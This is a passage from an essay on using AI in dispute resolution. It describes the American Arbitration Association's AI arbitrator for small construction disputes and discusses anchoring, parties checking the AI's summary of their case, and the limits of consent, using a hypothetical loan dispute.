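In November 2025, the American Arbitration Association, which administers private arbitration, introduced an AI arbitrator for low-value construction disputes that need no witnesses. According to Milo, the AI reads and summarises the submissions, and the parties check the summary for accuracy. The AI then drafts an award, which a trained human arbitrator reviews and finalises. Arbitration rests on consent, so the parties know about the AI and have agreed to it.

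Here the AI writes a draft before the judge decides, which risks anchoring the judge to the draft. This procedure may still do better on procedural justice than one in which the judge decides first but never tells the parties about the AI, because the parties have chosen it and can correct the AI's account of their case before it affects the result.

A court could copy the check on the summary without letting AI propose the outcome. If Ms Chen saw the summary in the loan case, she would notice within minutes that it left out her neighbour, whereas a judge might never notice. Some parties would use the check to reargue their case, and people without lawyers might miss important omissions. But it would be an easy way to catch the errors that are hardest for a judge to see.

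Consent is harder to copy, because two building firms arguing over an invoice can agree to a quick, cheap procedure, but a defendant facing prison has no comparable choice. Even in the loan case, Ms Chen might agree to an AI draft only because the alternative is a year's wait, and Mr Li might refuse because the wait suits him. A court that offered the choice would also have to interpret its satisfaction surveys carefully, since most people who opted in would already trust AI.
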